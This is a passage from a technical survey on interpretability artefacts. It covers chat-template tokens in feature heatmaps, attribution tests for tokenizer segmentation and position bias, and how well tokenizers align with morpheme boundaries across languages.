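| Information the model lacks | 39% | "What is the current Gold price?": 52.4 | "What determines the current Gold price?": 0 |

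The feature for detail fires almost entirely on tokens that are the same in both recipe prompts. Its activation is 80.6 when the prompt asks for a "lengthy" recipe and 19.9 when it asks for a "super short" one. The template tokens can't explain this difference, so the model must have carried information from the request to those positions. These are a few selected features in one small model, but they show that activation on template tokens isn't always noise.

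Deleting template tokens from a heatmap can therefore hide real causes. Without them, the feature for detail would lose 93% of its activations and might appear not to respond to the recipe request. A reader could then conclude that the model didn't represent how long the answer should be. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin et al., 2025) found that safety-related decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, also draw on the template region in a range of models.

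A highlight on a turn marker doesn't show which words of the request mattered. For a request for a detailed recipe, the heatmap would have its strongest colours on tokens such as the end-of-turn marker, "model" and the newlines, and little or no colour on "detailed". A labeller relying on the highlighted tokens might call this "a feature for the start of the model's turn" because it fires there, and miss what it detects.

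Tracing the activation back to the input tokens shows which words contribute to it. The two recipe prompts are a simple example. They differ only in "detailed" and "one sentence", so that change accounts for the whole drop in activation from 82.2 to 0. But "detailed" may not be enough by itself, because the feature might also need a word such as "recipe" or "give".

An attribution method can do the same for every word, using the feature's activation at one template position as the output $F$. The baseline should keep the template tokens, as it should keep BOS, so that the method divides the whole change in activation among the words of the request. Removing the marker would also remove the position where the feature fires, so the marker could score as highly as "detailed" even though it is present in every request.

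Attribution scores also depend on the layer at which the attribution stops. Attributing an answer to the vectors at layer 13 could give the template positions high scores, because by then they contain information from the request. Attributing the same answer to the input vectors traces that information back to the request's words. Both results can be correct, but a display needs to make clear whether it shows where the information is at a middle layer or where it came from.

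### Conventions for omitting or selecting template positions

Researchers have to decide how to treat template positions in displays, averages and training data. Leaving them out of a display makes the user's words easier to see, but hides features such as the one for detail. Leaving them out of the model's input is a much bigger change, because the chat model then processes text in a format unlike the one it learned to answer. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal et al., 2026) used the standard chat template to test all its models, even those trained without it, so that the tests would reflect real use. For the same reason, an explanation of a chat model's behaviour should normally come from a run with the template, even if the display leaves the template out.

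Replacing special markers with ordinary text doesn't remove the problem either. In the "User:" and "Assistant:" format, "Assistant:" still comes after the whole request and just before the answer, so information could collect there too. A filter that checks only for special tokens would miss this label.

Skip lists are more selective. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares the input attributions for a model's answer with those for its explanation of that answer. It excludes a list of tokens, such as punctuation and formatting markers, to reduce noise and focus on meaningful input. This is reasonable for that comparison, because if the same formatting tokens ranked highly in both attributions, the explanation would look more consistent with the answer than it was.

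A skip list can still remove too much or too little. A newline in the template is the same token as a newline in a poem the user pasted in, so skipping it removes both. Skipping question marks can hide the token that turns a statement into a question. A list that includes the role name "model" and ignores spaces when comparing text would also remove "model" from "Which model is cheaper?". A list of only special tokens would leave the template's role names and newlines in the display. Identifying template tokens by their position in the formatted conversation avoids these errors. For complete attributions, the display should also report the total score of the tokens it leaves out, as it should for BOS.

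Some analyses read only the last template token before the answer, which in Gemma is the newline after "model". The model predicts the first token of its answer there, and reading it gives one vector per prompt at a comparable position. But this misses features that fire at the end-of-turn marker and not at the final newline, even though later answer tokens can attend directly to the marker. Features for the same concept can also fire in different places. Minder and colleagues found two that respond to false statements by the user, one with 16% of its activations on template tokens and the other with 48%. In late layers, the vector at the final newline may also mostly represent the first word of the answer rather than the request.

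Which token comes last also depends on software settings. Hugging Face's library has an option that adds the opening of the model's turn. Without it, the sequence for "Where is Paris?" ends at the newline after the user's turn, three tokens earlier. Activations reported "at the last token" in two studies may therefore come from different positions. Taking the maximum over all five template tokens after the request is less sensitive to this setting, but it makes the result harder to link to a specific step in the computation.

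Averaging a feature's activation over the response works well for properties that persist throughout an answer, such as its language or tone, but poorly for finding what the model detected in the request. If the feature for detail fires only before the answer begins, its average over the response is zero, however strongly it fired. Brief activity within the answer is also diluted, as it is in the averages that chunk-level SAEs use. In Minder and colleagues' test, the divergence without any swap was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens as over the full response, so a single average understates how strongly chat training affects the start of an answer.

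## Tests for tokenizer and position artefacts

Most of the distortions described so far come from how a text is split, where it appears in the input, or how its tokens are grouped. An analyst can vary each of these without changing the words being explained, and see whether the explanation changes. Four tests cover the main cases:

| Test | What to do | Result if the explanation is sound | Main limit |
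|---|---|---|---|
| Re-segmentation | Feed the same string, split into different tokens | Same output, similar word scores | The model may process the new tokens differently |
| Position shift | Add neutral text in front | The highlight stays with the word | Added text is never completely neutral |
| Bias measurement | Score texts in which no position or token should matter | No systematic preference | The preference may be the model's and not the method's |
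| Grouping control | Compare meaningful groups with random groups of the same sizes | Meaningful groups do better | Random groups can break up words |

Scores can vary for reasons unrelated to tokenization or position, so it helps to repeat the original calculation unchanged before running any of these tests. Sampled Shapley values differ from run to run, and the model's output may too. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and varied only how they were run. At reduced numerical precision, changing the shape of the batch containing a text shifted predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points. At full precision, it changed no labels. Both sides of a comparison should therefore use full precision and the same batch size.

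### Feeding the same string under another segmentation

A tokenizer normally gives each string one segmentation, called the canonical segmentation, but its vocabulary allows many others. If "unhappiness" is normally un | h | appiness, the analyst can bypass the tokenizer and give the model un | h | app | iness. The analyst then checks that the model's output stays the same and compares the word scores from the two segmentations. The attribution method should group each word's tokens before calculating scores, because token scores merged afterwards can change with the number of tokens alone.

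The test is only useful if models can read unusual segmentations. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They drew random segmentations from all those finer than the canonical one, and also split the text into single characters. The table shows how much of its original performance each model kept on average:

| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
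|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Under random segmentation, Qwen lost only 1.8 points on one set of science questions but 16.8 points on a set of pronoun puzzles. An analyst therefore has to check the output for every text. Performance also tended to fall as the segmentation became finer, and models without instruction tuning produced garbled text when given character-level input.

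The results are worse outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six tasks. Random segmentation lowered performance on average by 23.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% in Qwen3-8B and 9.9% in Gemma-3-12B. On one benchmark, most of the loss remained when they used only segmentations within 5% of the canonical length, so the position of the boundaries matters as well as the number of tokens. The test is barely possible in some languages, such as Tamil in Qwen, where the canonical segmentation is already close to single characters and leaves few alternatives.

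Segmentations of similar length are better for this test because they keep the input closer to what the model normally receives. Finer segmentations also require more queries if the method scores single tokens, as Karakaya and Ercetin argue. Using several alternatives is better than using one, since a single split may be unusually hard for the model to process.

### Whether the model sees the same word

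A model can give the right answer without treating the two segmentations as equivalent. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to repeat unusually segmented words and correct any typing errors, and it succeeded 92.0% of the time. They then showed it a misspelling of a word beside the correct spelling in an unusual segmentation, and asked which was misspelled. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could evidently identify the word but not tell that its spelling was correct.

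Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, describe a related failure in generated text. They bracketed 5% of the words in news articles, excluding very common words such as "the", and told open-weight models to replace only the bracketed words. In more than 11,000 trials, models sometimes wrote the same word with different tokens, such as un | bel | ievable for "unbelievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call these phantom edits and argue that the models treated a new segmentation as a new word. When they blocked the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to roughly 0–5% of outcomes and genuine replacements became more common.

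But the brackets may explain many of these cases. In Gemma3-4B, about 72% of phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token, and the researchers attribute this largely to pairs that differ only in a leading space. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so a model that copied the word and dropped the brackets would produce a phantom edit without treating it as a new word. The researchers also sampled the outputs randomly, which can produce unusual tokens. The misspelling test is better evidence that models can treat two segmentations of a string as different.

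### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives "Her unhappiness ruined dinner" a score of 0.9 for negative sentiment. Only "unhappiness" and "ruined" affect the score, which is 0 without them. A word counts as absent if any of its tokens is missing. The canonical segmentation has three tokens for "unhappiness" and one for "ruined". The test splits "ruined" into two tokens, ru | ined, and the score stays at 0.9.

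The table compares two ways the model might behave after the split. Each pair of Shapley values gives "unhappiness" first and "ruined" second.

| | Canonical segmentation | New segmentation, same behaviour | New segmentation, changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with only "unhappiness" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Score with only "ruined" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Score with both words | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
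| Token values, summed by word | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.46 | 0.62, 0.28 |
| Values with words as units | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.30 |

Under the canonical segmentation, the two words together add $0.9 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.4$ beyond their separate effects. Token-level Shapley values divide this equally among the four tokens, so "unhappiness" gets $0.2 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.4 = 0.50$. After the split, the same amount is divided among five tokens, and "unhappiness" gets $0.2 + \tfrac{3}{5} \times 0.4 = 0.44$. The top-ranked word changes from "unhappiness" to "ruined", although the model responds to every combination of whole words as before. Shapley values computed with whole words as units don't change. In this case the new ranking comes entirely from how the method divides credit, and neither token-level ranking is evidence about which word matters more.

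In the last column, the model relies less on "ruined" once it is split. Accordingly, the top-ranked word changes from "ruined" to "unhappiness" when the values are computed with words as units. This change doesn't appear in the summed token values, where "unhappiness" ranks first both times.

An unchanged prediction and a different top-ranked word aren't enough to tell which of these happened. Recomputing the scores under both segmentations, with words as units, can distinguish them. If those scores agree, the explanation doesn't depend on the split, but it may still be inaccurate. If they disagree, the original explanation may still be right for the canonical input, which the model receives in normal use.

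### When a changed attribution is correct

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a change in attribution is not necessarily a fault in the method, even when the text's meaning and the prediction stay the same, because the model may have reached the same answer in a different way.

To show this without relying on an attribution method, they built a sentiment classifier in two parts. One part selected about 20% of the words, and the other made the prediction from those words alone, so the researchers could see which words it used. They then replaced 10% of the words in each sentence with similar ones, searching for a version that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. For 31.8% of sentences, they found a version in which the classifier used none of the same words, even counting synonyms as the same. The figure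 was 50.5% when they replaced 20% of the words. An attribution method that highlighted the same words in both versions of such a sentence would have been wrong.

These are worst cases from a deliberate search that changed words rather than segmentations, so the percentages don't predict how often re-segmentation has this effect. But re-segmentation can change the computation. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of ten-digit numbers in threes from the right instead of the left, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Ghosh and Jyothi found that the final vector of a re-segmented sentence was less likely to match the vector of its translation, so the split also affected the model's representation of the whole sentence.

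An unchanged label is weak evidence of an unchanged computation, especially with only two possible labels, because an unrelated computation could give the same label half of the time. Comparing probabilities is a stricter test. Ju and colleagues also suggest leaving out texts on which the model has low confidence. Another check is to compare the vectors at each word's last token, because Busigin and Pinter found that the similarity of these vectors predicted whether a split word would behave like the intact one. If the probabilities and vectors barely change but the word scores change, the attribution method is the more likely cause.

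### Moving a word to another position

Adding neutral text in front of a passage shows whether a token's high score comes from the word or from its position. In the earlier example, the model has no BOS token, and "un" gets the highest score in a text beginning un | h | appiness. The analyst adds "This is a short letter." in front and runs the method again. If the high score moves to "This", it came mainly from the attention sink at the first position. If it stays on "un", the token itself probably matters. The test requires several introductions of different lengths, because any one of them might affect the meaning.

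This procedure can't detect a preference for recent tokens, because the word stays the same distance from the end. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) made such a preference detectable by moving a ten-word window through a text one word at a time, so that every word they scored appeared once at each position. For each window, they used a method related to integrated gradients to measure how much each word's position contributed to the next-word prediction at every layer.

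They averaged these scores over all the words to get a profile of importance by position. In each of four models, including Llama-3-8B, correlations between the profiles from eight natural texts and one text with its words scrambled were above 0.99. The last two positions received roughly 30–40% of the importance in the early layers, compared with the 20% they would receive if it were spread evenly, and their share rose with depth. In the final layer, almost all of the importance was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

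Averaging over many words removes most of the differences between them, so the high correlations don't mean that the content of individual words is irrelevant. The profile is more useful as a reference, since a high score that is unsurprising on the last word of a prompt would be worth investigating in the middle.

Position can change the model's behaviour as well as the attribution. Kasa and colleagues varied the amount of padding, filler tokens that the model can't attend to. In their GPT-2 classifiers, left padding raised the position number of every real token and changed about one in five labels. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect. Left padding changed no labels in a Qwen3 model with rotary embeddings, as expected, because it leaves the distances between real tokens unchanged. Padding therefore isolates the effect of position numbers in models like GPT-2. It should have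 no effect in rotary models, so the analyst has to add real text to test position there.

Even irrelevant text can substantially change activation heatmaps. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) compared 1,000 prompts with altered versions, using 27 SAEs for eight language models and reading the features at the same word each time. In all 27 SAEs, adding irrelevant context or wrapping the prompt in a different format changed the features more, on average, than small edits to wording or punctuation did. A feature that stops firing after the position shift may therefore be responding to the new context rather than to the new position.

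Too little context can also prevent a feature from firing. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used generated texts meant to activate particular features, and about 30% of these texts had five or fewer tokens before the target token. Most of those still activated the feature, but failures were more common when the preceding text was short. If a feature fires only after introductory text is added, the original heatmap may have started too close to the target token.

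### Measuring a method's own preferences

An attribution method may favour certain positions or tokens whatever the text contains. To test for this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, and gave them random labels so that there was nothing to learn. They then trained two bidirectional models, BERT and ModernBERT, to predict the labels, repeating the training with ten random seeds. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance level.

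The researchers applied six attribution methods and recorded the highest-scoring token in each sequence. Without any bias, it should fall on each position equally often. They measured the departure from this pattern with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They did the same for preferences among types of token. The ranges below cover three artificial datasets:

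| Preference and method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Position, plain gradient | 0.39–0.53 | 0.05–0.66 |
| Position, integrated gradients | 0.11–0.23 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Position, LIME | 0.15–0.24 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Position, average of six methods | 0.21–0.31 | 0.06–0.31 |
| Type of token, average of six methods | 0.04–0.19 | 0.06–0.29 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in most cases. ModernBERT generally had less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens. Two common measures of an explanation's faithfulness were close to zero for every method, so they did not distinguish the plain gradient from the other methods.

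Kamp and colleagues also ran a more natural test, in which the same two models learned to recognise descriptions of cause and effect. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six orders, so without position bias the highest-scoring token would fall in each sentence position a third of the time. The models classified the texts almost perfectly, and the biases were fairly small. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT, the distance was only 0.01–0.03 on non-causal texts, but on causal texts it ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of Shapley values. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the artificial test, which had 20 positions instead of three.

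The researchers expect the bias to come from the methods rather than the models, but their results don't fully separate the two. A classifier trained on random labels may respond more to the first token of its input, and a method that highlights this token would then be right. The preferences also differed between training runs, which suggests that the trained model contributes to them. But different methods gave different patterns for the same model, so the model can't be the only source.

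Kamp and colleagues also suggest treating a method with more suspicion when it disagrees with the others. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose position preferences differed most from the rest was also the furthest from an even distribution. However, this result is nearly guaranteed when most methods distribute their preferences almost evenly.

The figures cover only the top-ranked token in two models with fewer than 150 million parameters. An analyst studying a large language model should run the same kind of test on that model, for instance by shuffling the words of many texts and averaging the scores at each position. Reporting the resulting profile beside the explanation is safer than subtracting it from the scores, since part of the profile may reflect how the model really works.

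### Comparing meaningful groups with random ones

Grouping tokens into words or sentences often makes explanations more stable, but any larger units could have this effect, whatever they contain. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared Shapley-based scores for tokens and sentences on three datasets with four models. They trained each model twice from different starting values and measured how much the top-ranked quarter of units overlapped between the two versions. The typical overlap was higher for sentences in 8 of the 12 cases. With BERT on film reviews, the top sentences were identical in 53% of reviews and the top tokens in none.

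Part of this difference comes from the number of units. In a text of four sentences, the top quarter is a single sentence, so two random rankings put the same sentence first 25% of the time. In a text of 200 tokens, the top quarter has 50 tokens, and two random rankings will practically never select the same 50. A comparison between sentences and tokens therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the sentences being meaningful.

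Comparing sentences with random groups of the same sizes can show whether grouping tokens by sentence helps because of the sentence boundaries or only because of the group sizes. If a text has sentences of 12, 5 and 20 tokens, the control might cut it into consecutive chunks of 20, 12 and 5 tokens. The analyst repeats this with many random cuts and compares the results on the measure the grouping is supposed to improve, such as stability or the drop in output after removing the top group. If the real sentences do better than all of 99 random groupings, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1%. If they do no better than most, the benefit comes from the size of the groups.

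Mei and Ma used a similar control for sets of SAE features. They selected features that changed consistently when they altered a prompt. These features changed in the same direction in 95.2% of new alterations. Random sets of the same size, drawn from the features with the largest changes, reached 75.8%, so the selection method explains only part of the 95.2%.

Random groups can also show what a meaningful grouping adds. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) scored groups of training examples instead of tokens. The most important random groups of 64 examples were about half helpful and half harmful, while the most important groups of similar examples had only positive scores. A random group's total can therefore hide effects that cancel out. The same could happen with a chunk of text that joins the end of a complaint to the start of a compliment.

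The random-group control is harder to interpret for words than for sentences. Random groups of tokens often contain parts of words, so real words might do better only because removing them leaves no fragments. Analysts can avoid this problem when testing phrases or sentences by building the random groups from whole words. Some fragments are inevitable when testing words or morphemes, so an advantage over random groups is weaker evidence that these units are meaningful to the model.

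## How well tokens match morpheme boundaries

A token's score can represent a morpheme only if the token begins and ends where the morpheme does. How often this happens depends on the tokenizer and the language. It also depends on the reference segmentation, because linguists don't always agree on where to divide a word.

### How languages build words

Many words consist of a stem, which carries the main meaning, and affixes such as prefixes and suffixes. Inflection gives another form of the same word, as when "launch" becomes "launched". Derivation makes a new word, as when "happy" becomes "unhappy" and then "unhappiness". Derivational affixes often matter more to someone reading an explanation, since "un-" reverses a word's meaning, while "-ed" only changes its tense.

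Agglutinative languages string affixes together, mostly with one function each. *Morpheus* (Şakar, 2026) gives the Turkish example ev-ler-imiz-de, "in our houses", whose suffixes mark number (plural), possessor ("our") and case ("in"), in that fixed order. Fusional languages pack several functions into one ending. In the Czech adjective rýžový ("made of rice"), the final -ý marks case, gender and number together, so splitting the word further could not give each function its own score. Many languages, such as Hindi, mix the two types.

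Arabic and other Semitic languages also build words by interleaving a root of consonants with a pattern of vowels. The words kataba ("he wrote") and kātib ("writer") share the root k-t-b, and their vowels distinguish the verb from the noun. Splitting a word into consecutive pieces can't separate the root from the vowels, so no token can match the root alone. Boundary scores are still meaningful for Arabic prefixes and suffixes, but not for roots and vowel patterns.

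### Where the boundary is unclear

Spelling and sound changes blur boundaries even in languages that attach affixes to the ends of a stem. *SuTRA* (Rathore, Gole and colleagues, 2026) handles changes such as "happy" to "happi" by recording the dictionary root separately from the place where the written word divides. Its labelling instructions for English give "run" as the root of "running", but the root alone doesn't determine the boundary, because the second "n" could go with either piece.

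In Nepali, a morpheme boundary can fall inside a written unit. Shrestha and Pradhan (2026), in *Preserving Morphemes*, give the example of gar + eko, which becomes gareko. Nepali script writes the "e" as a mark on the preceding "r", so a cut between them would leave a token that starts with a bare vowel mark. They leave such words uncut at that point and adjust their reference to match. Other strings have two possible analyses. The noun khānā ("food") looks the same as the verb stem khā ("eat") with the ending -nā, and they can be told apart only from context.

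Morphological databases also disagree about where boundaries fall. Stephen and Libovický (2026) point out in *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features* that one database splits the German Wolkenkratzer ("skyscraper") into Wolke + n + kratz + er, while another treats it as a single unit. A tokenizer that outputs Wolken | kratzer finds one of three boundaries according to the first database and makes a false cut according to the second.

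### Precision, recall and F1

Let $G$ be the set of true boundaries in a word and $P$ the set of boundaries between its tokens. Boundary precision is the share of the tokenizer's cuts that are correct, and boundary recall is the share of true boundaries that it finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

F1 combines them into one number that is high only if both are high:

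$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The true boundaries of "unhappiness" come after characters 2 and 7. The split un | h | appiness has boundaries after characters 2 and 3, so one of its two cuts is correct and it finds one of the two true boundaries. Its precision and recall are both 1/2. Other splits of the same word show how the measures differ:

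| Split | Cuts after characters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| un + h + appiness | 2, 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| unh + app + iness | 3, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| un + happiness | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Single characters | 1 to 10 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Whole word | none | undefined | 0 | undefined |

A tokenizer that splits every word into single characters would get a perfect score on recall alone. The original version of MorphScore, a widely used alignment test, had this weakness. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) uses F1 instead, noting that the original MorphScore did not penalise incorrect boundaries.

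A stricter measure counts tokens that match whole morphemes instead of boundaries that match. In un | h | appiness, only "un" is a morpheme, so precision and recall are both 1/3. This measure is more useful for interpreting token scores, because a token next to a correct boundary may still not be a morpheme.

### MorphScore in 70 languages

In *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025) extended MorphScore from 22 languages to 70 and added a precision measure. They took words from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts with grammatical annotations, and compared each word with its dictionary form. They treated the longest string the two share as the stem, and anything before or after it as a prefix or suffix, so "launched" becomes launch + ed. They kept only words whose pieces join to form the original spelling, and dropped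 languages with fewer than 100 such words.

This method makes a large test possible, but its reference segmentations are coarse. The dictionary form of "unhappiness" is "unhappiness", so the method finds no boundary in it and leaves it out. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well tokens match derivational boundaries. The method also treats everything after the stem as one suffix. It would split the Turkish evlerimizde into ev + lerimizde, so a tokenizer that correctly output ev | ler | imiz | de would have a precision of 1/3. This may partly explain low precision in agglutinative languages.

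Arnett and colleagues' data mostly lacks words whose morphemes are interleaved, as in Semitic languages. They write that no Semitic language had enough usable words, yet their tables include scores for Hebrew, presumably based on words with ordinary prefixes and suffixes.

Words that the tokenizer keeps whole are also hard to score. Counting them as perfectly aligned raises the score of any tokenizer with many whole words in its vocabulary, but leaving them out gives a tokenizer no credit for not splitting them. Arnett and colleagues recommend leaving them out and giving frequent words more weight, because this setting predicted model performance slightly better than the others. For token-level explanations, whether to count them depends on the purpose, because a whole-word token is easy to read but can't show whether the prefix or the root mattered.

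The scores vary widely between languages and tokenizers. The table compares Llama 3 with XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta whose tokenizer had the highest precision overall:

| Language | Llama 3 precision | Llama 3 recall | XGLM precision | XGLM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Spanish | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| German | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
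| Turkish | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Tamil | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Llama 3's result for Tamil resembles the single-character row in the "unhappiness" table. Its tokenizer finds nearly every morpheme boundary because it splits words almost everywhere. In Spanish and German it splits words less often but usually in the wrong place, so it is wrong to assume from English examples that tokens roughly follow morphemes in these languages.

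Arnett and colleagues then compared alignment with the published results of five model families on seven tasks. Alignment measured by recall explained 2.4% of the variance in performance, and alignment measured by precision explained 0.5%. The correlation was slightly negative, so models with better-aligned tokenizers tended to perform slightly worse.

The negative sign probably doesn't mean that alignment does harm. Tokenizers trained on little text in a script tend to break it into tiny pieces, which raises recall in the same languages where the model has had little training. The analysis accounted for each language's share of the training data, but that share was an estimate for several models. It also didn't compare models that differed only in their tokenizer.

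### Unigram and byte-pair encoding in Telugu

In *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025) trained 72 small models in Telugu, Hindi and English, varying the tokenizer and keeping the training settings constant. They analyzed Telugu, an agglutinative language of southern India, in the most detail, using a new reference set of about 7,600 segmented words.

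They compared byte-pair encoding with Unigram, which starts from a large set of candidate pieces, discards the least useful ones, and then picks the most probable split for each word. In some versions, another program first divided the words into morphemes. This was either Morfessor, which learns recurring pieces from a word list without any annotation, or an analyser with hand-written rules for Telugu. The table shows average performance over all the Telugu tasks with the smallest and largest vocabularies:

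| Division before tokenizing | Byte-pair, 8,192 tokens | Byte-pair, 50,277 tokens | Unigram, 8,192 tokens | Unigram, 50,277 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Morfessor | 68.2 | 67.3 | 73.7 | 75.6 |
| Rule-based analyser | 67.7 | 65.6 | 73.9 | 74.3 |

The choice of algorithm changed scores by about 6 to 12 points. Dividing words first raised byte-pair encoding's scores by up to 2 points and lowered Unigram's scores with the larger vocabulary.

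Across the 18 Telugu tokenizers, alignment correlated moderately with performance, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between F1 and the overall average. After Vemula and colleagues accounted for the algorithm and the prior division, F1 still predicted results on grammatical tagging, name recognition and sentence parsing, but not on the other tasks. They call these findings exploratory because 18 data points are few for this many statistical tests and the models had only 8.5 million parameters outside their token vectors.

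The effects of algorithm and alignment are also hard to separate. In Nepali, Shrestha and Pradhan measured a boundary F1 of 0.53 for Unigram and 0.22 for byte-pair encoding at the same vocabulary size. If Unigram also aligns better in Telugu, an analysis that accounts for the algorithm first leaves less variation for alignment to explain.

One of the Telugu examples shows how much the score depends on the reference segmentation. The word ārthikābhivṛddhiki means "to economic development", and the reference marks only the boundary before the final -ki ("to"). Unigram split the word into ārthika | ābhivṛddhi | ki, so only one of its two cuts matches the reference, and its precision is 1/2. The cut counted as wrong falls between "economic" and "development", where the vowels of the two words have merged. A reader of token scores would probably find that cut useful.

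### A measure that needs no reference boundaries

Stephen and Libovický measure how well each token predicts the grammatical features, such as "verb" and "past", of the words that contain it. This avoids the question of where the morpheme boundary lies. The features come from lists of word forms, which exist for 169 languages.

The link between tokens and features comes from IBM Model 1, a method that early translation systems used to work out which words in two languages correspond. It begins with every pairing of a token and a feature in the same word as a possible match. It then repeatedly estimates how often each pair belongs together and updates the probabilities. The result is $P(f \mid s)$, the probability of feature $f$ given token $s$. A word with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and a set of features $F$ then scores

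$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{agg}_{f \in F} P(f \mid t_i),$$

and the tokenizer's score is the average over all words. The function agg combines the probabilities for one token, for example by taking their mean or maximum.

Suppose the tokenizer splits "walked" into walk | ed, and the highest probabilities are 0.7 for "verb" given "walk" and 0.6 for "past" given "ed". With the maximum as agg, the word scores their average, 0.65. If the split is wa | lked instead, the highest probability given "wa" is lower, say 0.3, because "wa" also occurs in words like "water" and "wagon". But "lked" occurs in "walked" and "talked", so the probability of "past" given "lked" may still be 0.6, which gives the word a score of 0.45. The measure penalises "wa" but not "lked", although "lked" isn't a morpheme either.

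Stephen and Libovický tested the measure on ten languages with three kinds of tokenizer and vocabularies of 2,000 to 80,000 tokens. When they averaged the probabilities and treated each feature separately, the rank correlation with boundary recall was between 0.72 and 0.98 in nine languages, but only 0.15 in Hungarian. The correlation with precision was much less consistent and often negative. Smaller vocabularies, which split words more, tended to score better. A high score therefore suggests that the tokenizer separates grammatical endings from stems, but the tokenizer may still make many unnecessary cuts.

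The measure could be most useful for words with no clear boundary, such as kātib, but none of the ten languages was Semitic. It also relies on grammatical features, so it would be of little use for the "un-" in "unhappiness", which changes the meaning but not the grammar.

### A tokenizer that follows morphemes

Shrestha and Pradhan built Papaya, a tokenizer for Nepali. The word sarkār ("government") appears in forms such as sarkārle, sarkārko and sarkārmā, and ordinary byte-pair encoding may give each frequent form its own token. Papaya first checks whether a word can be spelled as a known stem followed by a permitted series of affixes. The rules and affixes come from a published grammar, and the stems come mostly from a large collection of web text. If this analysis fails and the word is not common, simpler rules strip off likely suffixes.

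Papaya then puts an invisible character at each boundary it has found and runs standard byte-pair encoding, which can't merge across that character. No token can therefore span one of these boundaries, but byte-pair encoding can still split a long or rare stem into several tokens. The invisible characters are removed before the text reaches the model.

Seven native speakers, including the researchers Shrestha and Pradhan, agreed on the morpheme boundaries in 607 test words. Papaya's tokens reached an F1 of 0.859 on these words, compared with 0.218 for plain byte-pair encoding. Shrestha and Pradhan note that this result is almost guaranteed, since Papaya inserts the kind of boundaries the test measures. They also chose the words to cover particular constructions, so the score may differ on ordinary text.

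The effects on the model were much smaller. In models with 17 million parameters, Papaya's prediction error, measured in bits per byte, was 3.3% lower than that of plain byte-pair encoding after one pass through the data. But Papaya produces 16% more tokens, so its model trained for more steps. With equal steps, the advantage fell to 1.1%, and Morfessor with byte-pair encoding did equally well despite an F1 of only 0.457.

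The clearest benefit was in recognising names that contained a word missing from the task's training data. The table includes a control tokenizer that cuts every vowel sign off its consonant, with no regard to morphemes:

| Tokenizer | Tokens per word | Boundary F1 | Bits per byte | F1 on names with unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain byte-pair, equal steps | 1.40 | 0.218 | 0.4863 | 0.529 |
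| Vowel signs cut off | 4.40 | 0.177 | 0.5124 | 0.600 |
| Papaya | 1.63 | 0.859 | 0.4809 | 0.592 |

The control did as well as Papaya on these names, so the benefit may come from splitting words into smaller, more familiar pieces rather than from splitting them at morpheme boundaries. On all names together, Papaya's gain over plain byte-pair encoding with equal steps was not statistically significant. Grammatical tagging and news classification did not improve.

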